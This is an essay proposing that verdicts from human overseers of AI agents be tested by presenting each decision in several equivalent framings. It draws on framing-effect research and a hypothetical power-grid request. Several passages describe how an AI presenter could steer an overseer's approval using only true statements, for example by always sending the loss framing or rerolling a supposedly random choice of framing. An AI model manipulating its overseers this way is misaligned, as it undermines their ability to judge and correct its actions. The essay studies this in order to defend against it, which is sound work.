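# Testing human oversight verdicts by presenting each decision in several equivalent framings

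## The power of whoever describes the decision, and the proposed check

AI systems increasingly act as agents that send messages, change files and operate equipment on somebody's behalf. Before taking a step with serious consequences, such a system often has to ask a person, the overseer, for permission. The overseer's answer, usually approve or reject, is the verdict. Overseers mostly judge from a description of the action. Whoever supplies that description is the presenter, which is often the same AI system that would take the action.

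The same decision can be worded, ordered and laid out in many ways, each called a framing. Psychologists call it a framing effect when a change of framing alone changes a verdict. A presenter who knows about framing effects can steer an overseer while saying only true things. One proposed safeguard is to present each decision in several framings that ought to be equivalent, and to distrust any verdict that changes between them. The proposal combines ideas from decision research, welfare economics, survey method and recent work on the human ratings that train AI models, and has no single inventor.

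### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing effect. Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia answered short questionnaires that asked them to imagine the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

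| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme | Chose sure | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the averages give no reason to prefer either. Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical", but the majority choice differed between them.

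Each student saw only one wording, so the data cannot show that any individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, and ignoring sampling error, the drop from 72% to 22% means that at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. The share could be as high as 94%, because switches in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals.

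The explanation that Tversky and Kahneman offer is prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In its simplest case, an option that brings outcome x with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing, has the value w(p)·v(x). The function v measures gains and losses from a reference point, and w turns probabilities into decision weights. Two features of these functions produce the reversal:

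- v flattens out in both directions. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, and losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400.
- w underweights moderate and high probabilities, so w(1/3) is below 1/3 and w(2/3) is below 2/3.

When the outcomes are described as lives saved, it follows that v(200) is greater than w(1/3)·v(600), so the sure programme is preferred. When they are described as deaths, v(−400) is lower than w(2/3)·v(−600), so the gamble is preferred. The wording only moves the reference point, from "600 people dead" to "nobody dead". Tversky and Kahneman describe the theory as approximate and the effects as large but far from universal. This fits the table, where 28% gambled even when they read about lives saved. They had also seen the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

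Layout can also affect choices. In another problem from the same paper, 150 people made two choices on one page. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% picked the opposite combination, which is plainly better because it gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750. When 86 other people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

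Comparing framings shows which answer to discard here, but not in the disease problem, where Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is not obvious which preference a person should give up. So comparing framings can show that something is wrong without showing the right answer.

People with a stake in a decision have long understood that the way it is described can affect the choice. Tversky and Kahneman cite an example from the economist Richard Thaler. When a proposal would have passed some of the cost of card payments on to shoppers, the credit-card industry's representatives asked for the label "cash discount" instead of "credit-card surcharge". Both labels describe the same two prices, but shoppers mind a surcharge more than missing a discount.

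### Preferences that form during the answer

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar choices often have no existing opinion to report, so they form one as they answer. This is called a constructed preference. In the disease problem, the wording may therefore have shaped the students' opinions about risking lives, rather than leading careless readers to misreport opinions they already held.

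Much of Slovic's evidence concerns how a question is asked. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. When asked to choose between them, the gamblers split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

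People focused on the odds when asked to choose and on the money when asked for a price. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then ran experiments intended to discredit the finding, controlling for thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which are mostly absent when an overseer faces a one-off request.

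If overseers form their preferences from whatever considerations a description makes prominent, the presenter partly determines what they prefer. A slanted description would have less influence on an overseer who already had a settled preference, because it could only obscure that preference, and a careful reader might see through the slant. Fact-checking won't catch this influence, since a description can be slanted without containing a false sentence.

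Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean had drawn this conclusion about informed consent in medicine. A doctor who explains the options, frames them and asks for a decision helps create the patient's preference. MacLean did not think doctors could avoid this role. He wanted them to play it knowingly and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for this.

How much the description of a decision can influence an overseer depends on the decision. An overseer with a firm rule, such as that patient records never leave the hospital, has little left to decide when a request plainly breaks it. The description can have far more influence when a request trades one kind of harm against another.

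### Why this matters for overseeing AI

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that human judgement enters at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want. People curate training data, rate outputs, audit finished systems and monitor them in use. The paper names five bottlenecks in this supervision: people's judgement is biased and shifts with context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much material, they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they often lack the expertise to verify an AI system's work. The check addresses the first bottleneck, which includes framing effects, but does little for the others. For example, reading a request in a second wording will not give an overseer the expertise to tell whether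 a piece of control software works.

Much of the psychology behind this worry comes from short, artificial problems. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say that distortions such as anchoring contaminate the human feedback that trains commercial AI systems. But they add that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text.

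In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. This may have been a mistake, and one example doesn't show how often raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency across equivalent wordings as one sign that a rating expresses a real preference. Their test closely resembles the proposed check, but applies to training data instead of permissions.

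Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe the approval prompt as the main point at which human judgement enters an agent's work in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed, half of which broke the user's instructions. Two of their four interfaces contained identical facts, but one listed events in time order and the other linked the relevant events to a statement of their combined consequence. Volunteers approved 32.5% of the forbidden actions with the time-ordered list and 24.2% with the linked version. After adjustment, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals with the linked version to 3.8 points more. Because the interval includes zero, this is only weak evidence that arrangement matters when the facts stay fixed.

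Content from an AI can also pull people towards the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. On questions that an AI model had answered wrongly, where an overseer's independent opinion is worth most, panels of three unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for panels whose members first saw three candidate answers from a model. The comparison is only suggestive, because it is unclear whether participants were assigned to these conditions at random, and candidate answers add content as well as framing.

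### A request from a power grid

In a hypothetical case, an AI system manages a regional power grid that supplies 600 clinics. It asks permission to replace the manual procedure for shortages with an automatic controller. In a shortage, the manual procedure is certain to keep 200 of the clinics powered. The controller has a one-third chance of keeping all 600 powered and a two-thirds chance of keeping none powered.

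The gain framing of the request reads:

> In a shortage, the manual procedure will keep 200 of the 600 clinics powered. The automatic controller has a one-third chance of keeping all 600 powered and a two-thirds chance of keeping none powered. Do you approve the controller?

The loss framing reads:

> In a shortage, the manual procedure will leave 400 of the 600 clinics without power. With the automatic controller, there is a one-third chance that no clinic loses power and a two-thirds chance that all 600 lose power. Do you approve the controller?

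The numbers match those in the disease problem. If overseers respond as the students did, most will reject the controller under the gain framing and most will approve it under the loss framing. An AI system trying to get the controller approved therefore has a reason to send only the loss framing, which contains no false statements.

### The check, step by step

1. **Fix the fact base.** Before anyone writes a description, someone lists the facts that bear on the decision. For the grid, these include the number of clinics, what the procedure and the controller each do in a shortage, and the fact that approval removes the manual procedure. This list is the fact base, and errors in it will pass into everything that follows. It is safer not to take it from the AI system's own account. The linked interface that Hossain and colleagues designed, for instance, draws on a separate record of what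 the agent did.

2. **Write the framings.** Writers turn the fact base into several descriptions, adding and dropping nothing. The framings in which overseers actually see the decision make up the framing set. At a minimum the framings should be logically equivalent, which means that each must be true whenever the other is. A more demanding standard, information equivalence, also requires that the presenter's choice between framings tell the overseer nothing relevant.

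3. **Assign overseers.** Each overseer can see a single framing, as in the disease problem, or one overseer can see several. With one framing each, nobody can adjust an answer to match an earlier one, but two individuals may disagree simply because they value different things, so the comparison needs groups. Showing one person several framings removes that difficulty. It also lets the person recognise the question and repeat the first answer for the sake of looking consistent.

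4. **Collect the verdicts.** Overseers answer without seeing one another's verdicts. The form of the answer should stay the same throughout, because the casino gamblers ranked the same bets differently when they had to name a price instead of making a choice.

5. **Compare them.** A verdict that stays the same in every framing in the set is frame-invariant. Where each group saw one framing, the comparison is between approval rates.

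6. **Apply the fallback rule.** This rule, which the designers settle beforehand, determines what happens when verdicts differ. It might keep the manual procedure in place until someone has looked further.

### The argument behind it

The case for the check has four premises:

1. A sound verdict depends on the facts of the decision and not on how someone describes them.
2. The framings that the overseer sees are equivalent.
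3. So if the verdicts differ between framings, at least one of them does not follow the facts.
4. A verdict that stays the same across the framings may be relied on.

Premise 1 is a norm that most people seem to accept for their own choices. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would like their preferences not to depend on the framing, though they are normally unaware that other framings exist. The exceptions are cases where a description changes how an outcome feels to the person who lives through it, as when someone thinks of an expense as the price of a benefit rather than a plain loss. The framing is then part of what is at stake. The grid case is not an exception, because a clinic without power is in the same position whichever description the overseer read.

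Premise 2 is a claim about particular texts, so someone has to verify it for each set of texts. For example, readers may not take "will keep 200 powered" to mean exactly 200.

If both premises are granted, premise 3 follows, though its wording needs care. Tversky and Kahneman compare framings to viewpoints in a mountain range. If first one peak and then another looks taller as a traveller moves, at least one of those impressions must be wrong, even if the traveller can't find out the true heights. The analogy is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a decision has no objective standard like a mountain's height. An overseer might find the procedure and the controller equally good, in which case either verdict is defensible. But if that overseer rejects under the gain framing and approves under the loss framing, something other than the facts settled at least one of the answers. Premise 3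 applies to one overseer or to groups that are alike, because two people with different attitudes to risk can disagree about the controller without either having ignored the facts.

The other three premises establish that sound verdicts stay the same when the framing changes, but this does not imply premise 4, that verdicts which stay the same are sound. For example, an overseer who approves every request without reading it gives the same verdict under every framing.

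More attentive overseers can fail too. Suppose the controller's real chance of keeping all the clinics powered is one in ten. It would then keep 60 clinics powered on average, against 200 for the manual procedure. Both framings would still give the chance as one-third, because both come from the same fact base, so an overseer could wrongly approve the controller under both. The check can also miss a consistent misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass a consistency test while measuring something other than what the researchers asked for. An overseer might likewise take "powered" to mean full service when the controller counts a clinic with emergency lighting. Two framings also don't cover all the possible ones. Someone who rejects the controller under both the gain and the loss framing might approve it if the request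 presented the controller, rather than the manual procedure, as the default.

Premise 4 also requires that the fact base is true and complete, that the overseer understood and used it, and that no equivalent framing outside the set would have changed the verdict. Matching verdicts cannot establish any of these conditions, and an AI system that supplies the facts or writes the framings has some influence over all of them.

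## When two framings are equivalent

If two framings are not equivalent, an overseer who gives them different verdicts may have done nothing wrong. The test therefore needs a standard of equivalence and a way to tell whether a given pair meets it.

### Logical equivalence

In *Meaning and framing*, Fisher (2020) explains why so many pairs of percentages are logically equivalent, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. Her example is a basketball player who made 60% of his shots, or missed 40%. Every shot either goes in or misses, and the percentages add up to 100, so both sentences put the player at the same point on one scale. The grid request works the same way. "Will keep 200 of the 600 clinics powered" and "will leave 400 of the 600 clinics without power" are logically equivalent if the numbers are exact and every clinic either has power or doesn't.

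Logically equivalent descriptions are easy to find. *Framing effects and rationality*, a 2008 book chapter by Sher and McKenzie, gives the example of a cup that is a quarter full. The same cup is three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is one-eighth full. Anyone who heard that last description would wonder why the speaker had chosen such an odd one.

### What the choice of words gives away

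Logical equivalence may not be enough for the check. Sher and McKenzie accept that whatever follows from one description also follows from the other, but they point out that listeners get facts through a speaker's wording. An overseer who reads "400 clinics without power" also learns that the presenter chose this over "200 clinics powered". Speakers don't pick their words at random, so that choice may be evidence that bears on the decision.

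Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence, called information equivalence. Two descriptions meet this standard when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

The reasoning takes a few lines of probability. Let A and B be logically equivalent framings, and let C be a background condition that matters to the decision and that the overseer is unsure about. For the grid, C might be that the manual procedure does worse than the procedures in comparable regions. Suppose the presenter is likelier to use A when C holds than when it doesn't:

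P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)

Bayes' theorem then gives the overseer's odds on C after reading A:

P(C | A) / P(not-C | A) = [P(A | C) / P(A | not-C)] × [P(C) / P(not-C)]

The first bracket is greater than 1, so reading A raises the odds on C. If A and B are the only possible framings, B must be less likely when C holds than when it doesn't, so reading B lowers the odds. An overseer who ignored the wording would therefore discard evidence about C.

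Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers behave like this. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that similar results could come up with either colouring. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than its number of sides would suggest, which was black for the first group and white for the second.

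A listener can infer from the speaker's wording which die was probably rolled. Suppose the listener initially thinks the two dice are equally likely, then hears "black came up three times out of six". The probability that the die has one black side is now 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If the speaker had reported the number of whites instead, it would be about 21%.

Listeners make such inferences. Fisher reports an experiment by Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson in which participants read about Mary, who leaves her kitchen and returns to find that the contents of a glass have changed. Participants read Mary's description of the glass, then guessed whether it had been full or empty before she left. The table gives the share who guessed "full".

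| Contents now | Mary mentions how full it is | Mary mentions how empty it is |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, but the other two were large. Sher and McKenzie got a similar result with real water. They gave participants one full and one empty glass and asked for either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Participants who heard "half-empty" more often handed over the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that the participants had no idea the experiment was about the wording.

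Wording can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In another experiment, participants read about either a brilliant or a hopeless research team with the same success rate, then described the team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to report the rate in terms of successes when the team was brilliant. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, connect this with an older study in which people playing supervisors gave bigger budgets to a team with 30 successes in 50 projects than to one with 20 failures in 50. If speakers use positive wording mainly for teams they admire, the bigger budget is a sensible response to an implied recommendation.

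Defaults can work as recommendations too. Sher and McKenzie describe a study in which people were more likely to infer that policymakers favoured organ donation when donation was the default. An overseer could likewise take the default in a request as advice.

These results show that a shift in verdicts can be reasonable, but not that every shift comes from such reasoning. Leong (2017) describes a rival explanation, in which positive wording brings favourable associations to mind. Fisher prefers the information account, partly because it also applies to neutral words, which have no pleasant or unpleasant associations.

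The evidence is weaker for choices between a sure thing and a gamble, such as the disease problem and the grid request. Sher and McKenzie asked people which disease programme they preferred and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people mentioned both the saved and the dead when describing the gamble, whereas the original problem describes both programmes in the same terms. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown why using "saved" for both options should favour the sure one.

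### When the presenter is an AI system

An overseer who reads the grid system's loss framing might assume, as people do in ordinary conversation, that the system mentioned the 400 clinics losing power because 400 is unusually many. That inference is sound if the system mentions losses mainly when they are unusual. But a system that has learned which wording wins approval may use the loss framing every time. P(A | C) and P(A | not-C) are then both 1, and the framing carries no information about C. An overseer who still infers that 400 is unusually many has been misled, even though every sentence in the request is true.

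The wording might still reveal that the system recommends approval. Whether that is relevant depends on how much weight the system's judgement deserves. If it deserves some, designers can put the recommendation in the fact base, so that every framing includes it openly.

Designers can stop the wording from carrying hidden information by preparing both framings and tossing a coin to decide which one each overseer sees. The probability of A is then one half whether or not C holds, so the first bracket in the formula equals 1 and the odds on C don't change. This restores information equivalence as far as the choice between the two framings is concerned. The toss has to be independent of the facts and outside the presenter's control, because a system that can toss again until the loss framing comes up is choosing the loss framing.

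Overseers also have to know about the coin and trust that it is fair. McKenzie and colleagues observe that random assignment in an experiment makes the wording uninformative, but participants may not treat it that way. An overseer who has never heard of the coin, or suspects that it is rigged, will still read meaning into the wording. If verdicts then differ between framings, the overseers may have reasoned well from a false belief about how the wording was chosen. The check should still flag these verdicts, because they depend on something other than the facts. But the overseers may still have a settled view about the clinics, and a better explanation of the procedure might remove the disagreement.

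It is uncertain how much an explanation would help. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people. Making the speaker seem less free to choose the wording weakened the framing effect only occasionally, mostly when the same person saw both versions, but making the speaker and listener competitors instead of collaborators weakened it consistently. Announcing a coin toss will probably reduce the effect less than the algebra implies, and overseers may respond better to a reminder that the presenter has a stake in the answer.

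Designers can also state C outright. Sher and McKenzie describe experiments in which participants tested a rule such as "if a person has personality type Y, then they have genotype B", or its logical equivalent, "if a person has genotype A, then they have personality type X". Participants mostly thought that the person who matched the types named in the rule gave the stronger support. This makes sense if people usually phrase such rules in terms of rare things, since a match between two rare things is stronger evidence. The effect of the phrasing almost disappeared when the examples were realistic and participants were reminded which conditions were rare. In the grid request, both framings could report how many clinics comparable regions keep powered. Stating C deals only with background conditions that the designers have thought of, whereas a trusted coin toss deals with all of them.

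### Pairs that look equivalent

A coin toss can't help if the two framings give readers different facts. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, thinks this happens in the disease problem. The framings are usually treated as equivalent because if 200 of 600 people live, then 400 die. Mandel calls this "proof by arithmetic", and it works only if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200. People often use numbers as minimums. In a version of the problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, he asked participants how they had understood the number in the sure option, and 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most".

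In the grid case, suppose an overseer reads the numbers for the manual procedure as minimums and considers every possibility above them equally likely. "At least 200 clinics powered" then means an average of 400 powered clinics, while "at least 400 without power" means an average of only 100 powered. The controller averages 200 under either framing, so this overseer has good reason to reject it under the gain framing and approve it under the loss framing. Treating every possibility as equally likely is an extreme assumption, but any belief that the true number might exceed the minimum favors the manual procedure under the gain framing and the controller under the loss framing.

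Mandel found the framing effect only among participants who had read the numbers as minimums. He also tried adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved and 26% when it was described in terms of deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap was half as large, but each group had only about 38 people and the reduction was not statistically significant.

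In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) reported that they had repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" added. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 25% when it was described in terms of deaths. Mandel published a reply on his own website.

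Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, reports that others also failed to replicate Mandel's result. Some critics suspect that his participants, who were asked only after choosing how they had read the numbers, picked whichever reading made their choice look sensible. McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading is implausible for bets with money, which also produce framing effects. So how people read the numbers is unlikely to fully explain framing effects. It may still affect some overseers, and the precaution takes little effort. Yeo recommends that doctors either write "exactly" or give both numbers, as in "90 survive, 10 die".

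When Mandel gave both halves of the outcome, the share of people who read the number as "at least" fell from 64% to 24%, and the share who read it as "exactly" rose to 59%. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) found, in a study of 1,697 American adults, that some framing effect remains when descriptions are complete, although earlier studies typically found that it disappeared. If it did disappear, one complete description could replace the whole framing set. Because some effect remains, designers can describe outcomes in full and still test for framing effects.

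Rounding can make two framings no longer equivalent without anyone noticing. If 3 of 600 clinics lose power, then 0.5% lose it and 99.5% keep it. Rounded to whole numbers in the usual way, these become "1% lose power", which doubles the loss, and "100% keep power", which implies that no clinic loses power. Writers can avoid this problem by using counts, or by rounding once in the fact base before anyone writes the framings.

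Framings can also suggest different causes. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, noticed that the disease problem gives no reason why saving 200 people means losing the other 400. They gave 320 students eight problems about endangered lives or property. Half the students got versions that included a reason. In one, there was only enough medicine for 200 patients, and dividing it among all 600 gave a one-third chance of saving everyone. Without a reason, 64% chose the sure option in the positive wording and 36% in the negative. With a reason, the figures were 48% and 46%.

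The grid request has the same gap. "Will leave 400 clinics without power" could suggest that the manual procedure cuts them off, while "will keep 200 clinics powered" sounds like a rescue. If the real reason is that the backup supply can carry only 200 clinics, that belongs in the fact base and in both framings, because it could change what overseers think of the decision as well as how they read the numbers.

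When framings contain technical terms, whether they are equivalent can depend on who reads them. To an engineer, "the manual procedure sheds 400 clinics" and "the manual procedure cuts off power to 400 clinics" mean the same thing. An overseer from a health department may not know what "sheds" means here, and an engineer who vets the pair is unlikely to notice the problem. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and AI language models interpret research conclusions differently. It also found that, across participants, a conclusion in the past tense seemed narrower but slightly more credible than the same conclusion in the general present.

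Word order can also affect how people interpret equivalent sentences. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 American adults read a report about equal results in mathematics. It said either that girls did "just as well as" boys or that boys did just as well as girls. These sentences are logically equivalent because equality works in both directions, but the group named second sounds like the standard. Participants then answered which group was naturally more skilled. Among the 29% who didn't cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after reading that girls did as well as boys, compared with 35% after reading the reverse. Among the rest, the figures were 51% and 29%.

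"The controller is as safe as the manual procedure" likewise makes the manual procedure the standard. Designers can avoid the comparison by giving each option's record separately. Overseers may also infer priorities from the order of a list, though the evidence is mixed. Yeo cites evidence that it makes no difference whether survival or death comes first, while DeKay notes that listing the sure option first can sometimes enlarge framing effects. If designers randomize the order and tell overseers so, an item's position is no longer evidence of its importance.

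### Ways of certifying a pair

One method is to check whether each framing entails the other. A checker, who could be a person or an AI model, assumes that the gain framing is true and asks whether every sentence of the loss framing must then be true, then does the same in reverse. This catches rounding errors and missing facts. It works best if the checker must also list every assumption made, such as "200 means exactly 200" or "no clinic has partial power", so that the designers can write them into both framings.

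The weakness is that checkers may not notice their own assumptions. According to Mandel, decision researchers more often than not assume that readers take numbers as exact, and a checker who assumes the same would immediately judge the two framings equivalent. An AI checker may also read the text differently from the overseers who must act on it. And entailment can establish only logical equivalence. Information equivalence also depends on how someone chose between the framings and what readers believe about that choice, neither of which appears in the text.

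Writing every framing from one fact base helps prevent added or missing content. If the fact base is a numbered list, a reviewer can tick off each fact in each framing and question anything that isn't on the list. Tone is harder to control. The same entry could become "leaves 400 clinics without power" or "abandons 400 clinics", and a reviewer who only checks facts against the list might accept both.

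The most direct method is to ask readers what they understood. Designers give each framing to a separate group of people similar to the overseers, then ask how many clinics will have power, whether that number is a minimum, a maximum or exact, and why the others can't have it. They also ask whether this is better or worse than usual and which option the writer seems to prefer. Mandel's question about numbers and the question about Mary's glass are ready-made examples. If the groups give different answers, the framings conveyed different information.

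Asking readers whether two framings mean the same thing is less useful. Holmes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rated the sentences about girls and boys as fairly egalitarian, although the same sentences had swayed their judgements. The readers should be people who haven't given a verdict, since people may adjust their reading to fit a choice they have already made. Designers should also decide in advance how much difference between the groups they will tolerate, and recruit enough readers to detect it. Mandel's "exactly" groups still differed by 16 percentage points, and a small study can easily miss a gap of that size.

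Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky eventually favoured letting the decision maker look at both versions and judge whether the differences justified different choices. They expected people to want consistency. The data that McKenzie and colleagues collect are less clear. In two experiments by Deborah Frisch, 69% and 47% of the people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently agreed that the versions deserved the same answer. In a newer experiment, people who had switched answers rated switching as more reasonable than other people did (1.3 against 0.1, on a scale from −3 to 3). They may have noticed a real difference, or they may have been defending themselves. It is worth asking overseers who switch why they did so, but their answers can't certify that the two framings are equivalent.

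### Two ways to get it wrong

Each of these methods can accept framings as equivalent when they differ in substance. The check then penalises careful reading, because an overseer who notices that "at least 200 powered" and "at least 400 without power" describe different prospects will give different verdicts, and the check will count those verdicts as unreliable.

The opposite mistake is to reject a fair pair of framings because it changes verdicts. Yeo endorses another bioethicist's caution that if two wordings lead to different behaviour, that is some evidence that they convey different information. A changed verdict is therefore a good reason to look at the pair again. But rejecting every such pair would make the check circular, because only framings that left verdicts unchanged would remain, and every verdict would come out frame-invariant. It would also let a presenter with a stake in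 the decision dismiss any unwelcome result by claiming that the framings must not have been equivalent.

To avoid this, designers should certify that the framings are equivalent before they collect any verdicts. Anyone who later challenges a pair should have to name the difference and give evidence for it other than the changed verdicts. In the dispute over the disease problem, Jou and colleagues named a missing cause, supplied it, and found that the framing effect disappeared. Mandel named an ambiguity in the numbers, but when Simmons and Nelson removed it with the word "exactly", the effect remained. If someone objects that overseers of the grid took "200" as a minimum, designers can ask new readers how they understood the number, add "exactly" to both framings and collect new verdicts. If those verdicts still change with the framing, the ambiguity cannot fully explain the change.

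## How often people's verdicts change with the framing

In choices like the disease problem, the share of people choosing a given option usually shifts by 20 to 30 percentage points when different people see different framings. The shift is often smaller when the same people see both framings, though partly because people who have already answered one version tend to repeat their answer.

### When each person sees one framing

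LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested seven well-known framing problems on 365 Princeton undergraduates. No student saw more than one framing of the same problem. Five of the problems asked for a choice.

| Choice | One framing | Other framing |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble in the disease problem | 28% (lives saved) | 68% (deaths) |
| Took an even chance of $300 or $500 over a sure $400 | 28% (as gains) | 57% (as losses) |
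| Chose radiation over surgery for cancer | 27% (survival rates) | 51% (death rates) |
| Voted for Carl over Frank | 39% (Frank is the status quo) | 57% (Carl is the status quo) |
| Bought a $20 theatre ticket | 63% (after losing a ticket) | 83% (after losing a $20 bill) |

The other two problems asked what was fair, and the framing shifted those answers too. For example, students rated a cut in real wages as fairer when it came as a raise smaller than inflation. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the versions of the candidate and ticket problems differ in slightly more than their description. The candidate problem is still relevant to the grid request because that request could present either option as the default.

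LeBoeuf and Shafir found no evidence that thinking harder weakens the framing effect, although many researchers had assumed it would. They asked half the students to write a brief reason for each choice, and gave everyone a questionnaire measuring "need for cognition", which is roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Of 28 statistical tests that could have shown thought weakening the effect, only one was significant, and it was in the opposite direction. In the cancer problem, the students who gave reasons were the ones who showed a clear framing effect.

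A one-line reason may not require much thought. LeBoeuf and Shafir discuss an earlier experiment in which people had to think about a problem for 50 minutes before choosing. This weakened the framing effect in the disease problem, but a gap of 18 points remained. Their explanation is that someone who sees only one framing has no other answer to be consistent with. Thinking longer about "400 people will die" mostly means thinking more about the 400 deaths.

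Many other laboratories have found similar effects, though usually smaller than the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman first reported. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem. On average, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was framed as a gain and 41% when it was framed as a loss, a gap of 22 points. A more recent study varied the subject, the stakes, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points. Kühberger reports that correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, which can inflate such averages, made the estimated effect larger. *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe, 2025) contrasts framing research, which has fared better, with research on priming, in which a subtle cue supposedly changes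 later judgements.

Other kinds of framing have less dependable effects. Whether a message stresses the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it makes very little difference, and the effects are mostly not significant. For descriptions of food, such as "80% lean" and "20% fat", Kühberger cites a meta-analysis in which positive wording greatly improved people's attitudes (by 0.82 standard deviations) but barely changed what they intended to do (0.05). An overseer might therefore view a positively worded request more favourably and still reject it. Designers who collect ratings of how acceptable a request seems could see large framing effects that don't change the verdicts.

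Even the disease problem does not always produce the effect. In autumn 2020, Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans to imagine they were in charge of their state's pandemic policy. Lifting every restriction would cause 600 deaths a week. One way of loosening the rules would save 200 of those people, and another would have a one-third chance of saving all 600. Their choices differed by only about 5 points between the gain and loss framings, too small a gap to distinguish from zero.

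The responses don't support one possible explanation, that the stakes of a real pandemic made people take the question seriously and so weakened the framing effect. If that were true, the effect should have been smallest among the people closest to the danger. But among respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID, 66% chose the sure option in the gain framing and 46% in the loss framing. Among those who didn't, the figures were 54% and 48%. The 20-point gap in the first group is not statistically significant, since the group was small.

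Another explanation is that Gaines wrote "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that the two options save the same number on average. Both framings of the grid request also give the number of clinics out of 600. Gaines doubts that the wording is the main reason, because answers differed most from the original experiment in the loss framing, where the wording had changed less. Most other replications from 2020 found effects at least as large as those in a 36-team replication from before the pandemic. A reasonable first guess for the grid is therefore 20 to 30 points, but 5 points would not be very surprising.

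### When the same person sees both

As in the original disease problem, we can learn little from a gap between groups about how many individuals would change their verdict. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make this criticism of research on moral judgement, arguing that experiments showing each person only one framing cannot, by themselves, establish how unreliable people's judgements are.

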